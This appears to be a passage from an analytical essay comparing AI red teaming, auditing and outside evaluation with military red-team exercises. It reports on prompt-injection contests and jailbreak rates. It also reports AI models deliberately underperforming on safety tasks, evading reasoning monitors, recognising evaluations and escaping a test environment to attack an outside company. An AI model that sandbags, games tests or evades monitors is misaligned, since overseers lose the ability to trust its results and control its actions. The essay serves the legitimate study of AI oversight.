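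Brundage and colleagues wanted in 2020 to help AI developers convince outsiders of their claims. A narrow test also suits that purpose, because a regulator or customer can check a specific claim about a model more easily than a judgement about how people at a company think. This aim may have encouraged developers to narrow red teaming to tests of models, although the 2020 definition still included plans and organisations.

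*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* concedes some of this. Majumdar and colleagues think developers could standardise and automate much of the testing now called red teaming, and they admit that cybersecurity methods may not transfer to AI, whose behaviour is probabilistic. They did not try their framework on a real project, and a team that had to cover all seven stages would find it hard to tell when it had finished. A developer could keep the narrow test and give the questions about its plans to other people, but it should not present the test results as evidence that anyone has asked those questions.

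### What exists in late 2026

The leading AI developers now routinely run red-team exercises, which was the main recommendation of 2020. They have also begun to share their methods, as in the Frontier Model Forum's case studies. However, each company ran its own exercises and published them afterwards, a more modest step than the proposed community, whose members would have analysed cases together. Companies also disclose some accidents, another of the 2020 recommendations. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have reported incidents in which models under test reached systems outside the test environment.

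Outside auditing, which the 2020 report treated as a separate mechanism, moved quickly in the autumn of 2026. On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that uses the administration's term for AI. Anthropic's signatory was its chief executive, Dario Amodei, a co-author of the 2018 report. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

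1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do, and whether it behaves as intended, during training and deployment.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from these teams and auditors and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

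The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices.

Auditing differs from red teaming. Brundage and colleagues defined auditing in 2020 as a structured assessment of whether an organisation's present or past behaviour is consistent with principles, regulations or norms. An auditor needs a standard or claim to check, while a red team looks for failures that no standard may yet cover. A company could pass an audit of all its controls and still be exposed to a danger that nobody there has imagined. If its red team found that danger and the company ignored the finding, an audit might reveal the lapse.

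"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" (2020) called auditing a "meta-mechanism" because auditors could assess the quality of other safeguards, including red teaming. An auditor might ask how long the testers had, which attacks the company ruled out and what it did about the results. Auditing and red teaming can overlap, since an auditor may stage an attack to test a control.

The White House has blurred the distinction between monitoring a model and checking a company's controls. It said in a statement on 3 December, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that each company will "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December. The companies have until 31 January 2027 to adopt minimum internal standards, so an auditor hired on time might begin work a month before those standards exist. Stan (2026)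 points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and set no date by which auditors must finish.

The accord also does not define who may act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two companies could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour, and that a firm might review controls it had helped to design. Desai's company sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter qualifications, but people with no such business have asked for similar protections. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators that AI companies do not own, that have no other significant business with them and whose payment does not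 depend on their findings. The signatories also want each company to admit several organisations with different expertise and let them publish their disagreements. This would reduce the risk of uniform methods described in the 2020 footnote.

Anthropic, one of the six companies, had already gone further than the accord requires. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, now had a team with "employee-like access" at the company and would publish its risk assessments. In 2020, Brundage and colleagues proposed a similar arrangement, in which outsiders would see confidential information under secure conditions and report on whether the developer's claims were accurate.

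## How AI red-team exercises compare with the older record

### The mandate

METR's level of access at Anthropic is unusual. More often, a developer invites outside specialists to test a model before release and keeps most of the decisions for itself. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI’s Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, describe how OpenAI has worked since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022:

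1. OpenAI's staff decide which dangers matter most, based on early test results and what they expect the model to be able to do.
2. They choose testers to match. For GPT-4 they gave priority to fields such as the natural sciences and cybersecurity, and for DALL-E 3 to experience of misinformation and bias.
3. They choose which version of the model the testers will see.
4. They supply instructions, an interface and usually a set format for recording results. Testers looking for new risks may explore freely, while others get fixed topics.
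5. They decide which results break company policy, and turn some of them into automated tests.

The outside experts can add to the list of dangers once they start work. But OpenAI sets the question, chooses who answers it and judges the answers, so it acts as both sponsor and control group. Ahmad and colleagues mention testers' pay only briefly, as one way to protect people who handle disturbing material, and they describe no right for testers to publish. OpenAI reports selected results in its system cards, the safety documents it releases with new models.

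Critics of Team B complained that its members were alarmists. An AI developer may instead be tempted to understate risks, because a serious flaw can delay a product. Ahmad and colleagues argue that independent experts reduce "real or perceived conflicts of interest", but this depends partly on who pays them. In September 2026 Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate and red team its models from inside the company. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each firm expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay Accenture, although Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is too large to depend on one client, but it earns money by helping businesses adopt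 AI, so it has an interest in public confidence in the technology.

Control over publication can limit a tester as much as money can. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a risk assessment, not a red-team exercise, but it shows what an outsider with deep access may publish. METR published its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR could disclose the removals and describe which important evidence was missing. Readers therefore know how much they are taking on trust, which is more than the public knew about Van Riper's report while it was secret.

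Government testers offer another approach. In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, published on 1 December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a research body inside a government department, reported its own results for OpenAI's newest models. It tested them with their cybersecurity safeguards switched off to see whether they could break into a realistic company network that had no deliberately planted weakness. Both models succeeded.

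Testers employed or hired by a company can have much less standing, and junior ones are badly placed to tell a product director to delay a launch. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who tested generative AI or worked closely with such testing. Ten worked for technology companies (two as outsourced testers), five were university researchers, and two worked on government projects. Their average age was 26, and more than half had less than a year's experience. In one project, six junior red teamers faced 17 senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns.

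The study's researchers found some participants through other participants and did not check the interviewees' accounts against employers' records. The interviews can show how a company may weaken its red team, but not how often this happens or whether it happens at the leading American laboratories.

### The exercise

Eleven of Ren and colleagues' interviewees described testing that began only after developers had built the software, and four described testing just before release. By then, a flaw in the basic design could delay the launch. The organisers of Millennium Challenge faced similar pressure from their timetable.

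Two interviewees described pressure to let the defenders win. One said his boss hinted on the fifth day of testing that a win for the defenders would save trouble later. Another said his team had gained access to a weather-prediction system's sensors and could pause them. Managers first thought some of the team's fabricated weather disasters might be useful for promotion, then angrily ordered the attacks to stop. He said the defenders had no way to fix the weakness.

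The scope of a red-team exercise can determine its result in advance. A risk specialist who tested a government chatbot received a list of 4,000 to 5,000 sensitive terms and tried to make the chatbot produce them. This kind of test can show whether the chatbot avoids those terms, but not whether it gives dangerous advice in ordinary words.

The results also depend on which version of the model the red team tests. Ahmad and colleagues explain that testing an early version without safeguards can reveal a model's capabilities, but later changes may make the results obsolete. Testing the version meant for release shows whether the safeguards hold, but leaves less time to fix problems. Either choice is acceptable if the developer reports it, whereas the organisers of Millennium Challenge changed the rules midway through the exercise.

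Microsoft gives its testers a broader target. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company's AI red team had completed more than 80 operations on over 100 products by October 2024. The paper's eight lessons favour attacking the whole product, starting from the harm it could do where people will use it. Simple attacks that combine weaknesses in several parts often work better than mathematically sophisticated attacks on the model alone, and old security flaws matter as much as new ones. Automation helps testers cover more risks, but people must still decide what to look for and judge answers in fields such as medicine. Harmful content is common and hard to measure, and a standard set of test questions cannot reveal a kind of harm that nobody has yet defined. The last lesson is that the work of securing AI systems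 is never complete.

In one case, a model that accepted both text and images usually refused illegal requests in text but often complied when the same kind of request came through an image. A team that tested only the text input would have reported that the model was much safer than it was.

Public competitions come closer to free play. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, ran a three-week contest with $40,000 in prizes. An indirect prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page. To win, an attacker had to make the agent do something harmful and, in almost every scenario, hide this from the user. The contest produced these results:

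- 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios.
- 8,648 attempts succeeded, or about 3.2%.
- The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, and every model failed at least once.

Developers have since replaced most of these models, so the ranking is out of date, but the design is still useful. The organisers hid the models' names, and in most scenarios software checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action, while a separate automated judge scored its reply to the user. A referee following criteria fixed in advance has less room to rescue the blue side than the control group had in 2002.

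Each attacker could alter only one piece of outside material and had only one turn, so they could not respond to what the agent did. But they saw the whole earlier conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Real attackers would seldom know this much. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the attackers' success rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind, not as a forecast of real crime. Several AI companies helped design the scenarios, and some of their employees are among the paper's authors, so the contest was not fully independent of the companies it tested.

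### The findings

At Microsoft, the red team only identifies risks, and the product teams are responsible for reducing them. This means the testers don't have to defend their own repairs, but someone else decides whether a repair happens.

The law limits that discretion only loosely. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to conduct and document adversarial testing, and to assess and mitigate systemic, or large-scale, risks. The European Commission can demand further measures or have a model withdrawn. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their approach to catastrophic risks and summaries of their assessments. Neither law requires a developer to answer each red-team finding in writing, as Gerber wants military planners to do, or to fix a particular flaw before releasing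 a model.

Some developers would accept stricter rules. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legislation on risk assessment, testing, auditing and evaluators who work inside AI companies. Amodei also suggests letting a federal centre decide when a pause in training or release is necessary, according to Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. Companies would then no longer make that decision themselves, though they would still bear the cost of a pause.

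For now, developers decide for themselves how to respond to test findings, and OpenAI responded in two different ways in one recent release. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which Mowshowitz quotes and discusses in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), covers two models. Tests before release showed that they had become less resistant to jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to break its own rules. OpenAI responded by changing which high-risk requests the models refuse. Other tests found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was under evaluation, and that it was sometimes better at evading software that monitors its written reasoning. OpenAI disclosed these problems and released the model with what it called its strongest safeguards yet.

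The difference is understandable, since engineers can move a refusal boundary quickly but have no simple fix for a model that recognises tests. Still, the problem that was easier to fix led to a change in the product, and the release went ahead despite the finding that casts doubt on the other test results.

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the release of new models because its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests, were not yet good enough. Johnson puts the delay at six weeks, and Amodei said it could grow if progress by January was unsatisfactory. Whether red teamers or routine tests exposed the weakness, Anthropic acted on it, but the company had set the standard itself and made its own decision to enforce it.

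These cases are relevant to an older criticism that AI red teaming is mainly for show. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues reviewed company exercises and published research in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?* (2024). They found that the purpose of an exercise was often vague and that companies differed in what they tested, what they disclosed and what they did with the results. They accepted that red teaming could be useful, but argued that presenting it as a cure for every risk came close to theatre. Data & Society, a research institute in New York, made a related argument in *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms* (2023), recommending that developers combine red teaming with other forms of accountability.

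Red teams find flaws that companies then fix. Testers of DALL-E found wording that got past its ban on sexual images, and OpenAI strengthened the safeguard before release. Testers of GPT-4o, a later model that can speak, found that it sometimes imitated the user's voice, so OpenAI built a way to detect this. Microsoft's team found that an outdated component in a video-processing service could give an attacker access to internal systems. The service's developers updated the component and isolated it from the network.

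However, companies chose these examples, much as the consultants Zenko interviewed chose theirs. None of the accounts reports how many serious findings a company decided not to act on. The evidence shows that the exercises have some value, but it does not support the claim that a model is safe because a red team has tested it.

Ahmad and colleagues themselves write that red teaming needs "externally specified thresholds" and ways to hold people accountable for the risks it uncovers. Without a threshold set beforehand, a developer can see the result and then decide what counts as a pass. US Joint Forces Command could do the same when it graded its own exercise.

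### Where the comparison weakens

AI developers can stop, reset and repeat a test on the real product, which Kernan could hope to do only in simulation. Losing to the attackers in a test does developers almost no harm, so they have less excuse than a general for restricting the attackers.

Attackers can repeat their attempts just as cheaply, which changes the meaning of a result. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Applied to the lowest and highest rates that Dziemian and colleagues measured, the formula gives these figures:

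| Attempts | Chance of at least one success at 0.5% | Chance of at least one success at 8.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| 10 | 4.9% | 58.9% |
| 100 | 39.4% | More than 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | Almost 100% |

The calculation is only a guide, because some tasks were much harder to attack than others and some models never failed at particular tasks. But successes in the competition rose roughly in line with attempts, so the attackers as a group were not running out of ideas. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a larger contest. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, of which more than 62,000, or about 3.4%, succeeded. Using a selected set of attacks, the organisers defeated most models on nearly every task within ten tries.

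A single successful attack therefore matters less in a test of a model than in a test of a war plan. A commander may have one fleet and one chance, so losing the fleet even once in an exercise is alarming. Developers of a widely used model can assume that somebody will eventually succeed, and they need to know how often attacks succeed, what they cost and what consequences they have. Bullwinkel and colleagues accordingly describe the aim of security as making an attack cost more than it is worth to the attacker.

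Automation lets AI red teams measure such rates across many models, a kind of comparison no military red team could make between two armies. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 78 models and draws on 19 public competitions and 8.5 million red-teaming conversations. In its tests of safeguards against helping with chemical weapons, single attempts succeeded 1.4% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

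Automated attackers have their own problems. Kovacs (2026) reports in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra quietly underperformed when assigned to red teaming and other safety research, and that OpenAI's monitors mostly failed to detect this. METR reported in August that OpenAI had also failed to contain a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, and the agents being tested attacked an outside company.

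Unlike a military enemy, many of the people who cause a model to fail are ordinary users with no hostile aim. Bullwinkel and colleagues think it is probably worse when a model produces harmful content for someone who did not ask for it than when an attacker forces the same content out. Their team has therefore posed as users in distress as well as criminals. A small group of specialists will miss harms that depend on language, culture or occupation.

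*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 public pilot with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, open to any adult living in the United States. The 457 participants tried to make three language models give harmful advice about food, plan nonsensical trips or reveal the endings of films. The tasks were mild, but recruitment was far broader than in a typical company exercise. A later exercise in Singapore looked for bias across nine countries and their languages. In a follow-up to the American pilot, developers applied to have their own products tested, so companies with serious problems to hide could choose not to take part.

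Models also change faster than armies do. A red team's findings apply to the version it attacked, and an update can remove a flaw or bring it back, as the weaker jailbreak resistance of GPT-6.2 showed. Developers partly address this by turning the flaws people find into tests they can run on every new version. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI had GPT-4 generate many more requests from its testers' examples, then automatically checked whether the system refused them or rewrote them safely. Such tests preserve earlier lessons, which military organisations often fail to do, but the tests can also become outdated. Dziemian and colleagues note that attackers who adapt their methods have broken some defences that had scored perfectly on fixed tests, and plan to repeat their competition with new scenarios.

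The hardest difference to manage is that a model may recognise a test and behave better during it. People do this too, but testers can usually prevent it by keeping the exercise secret. A model may pick up clues in the test itself, and developers cannot be sure that they have removed them all. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limit of its own assessment the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes. A failure under test still proves that the model can fail, but a good result is weaker evidence than it appears because the model might have behaved differently in what it took to be real use.
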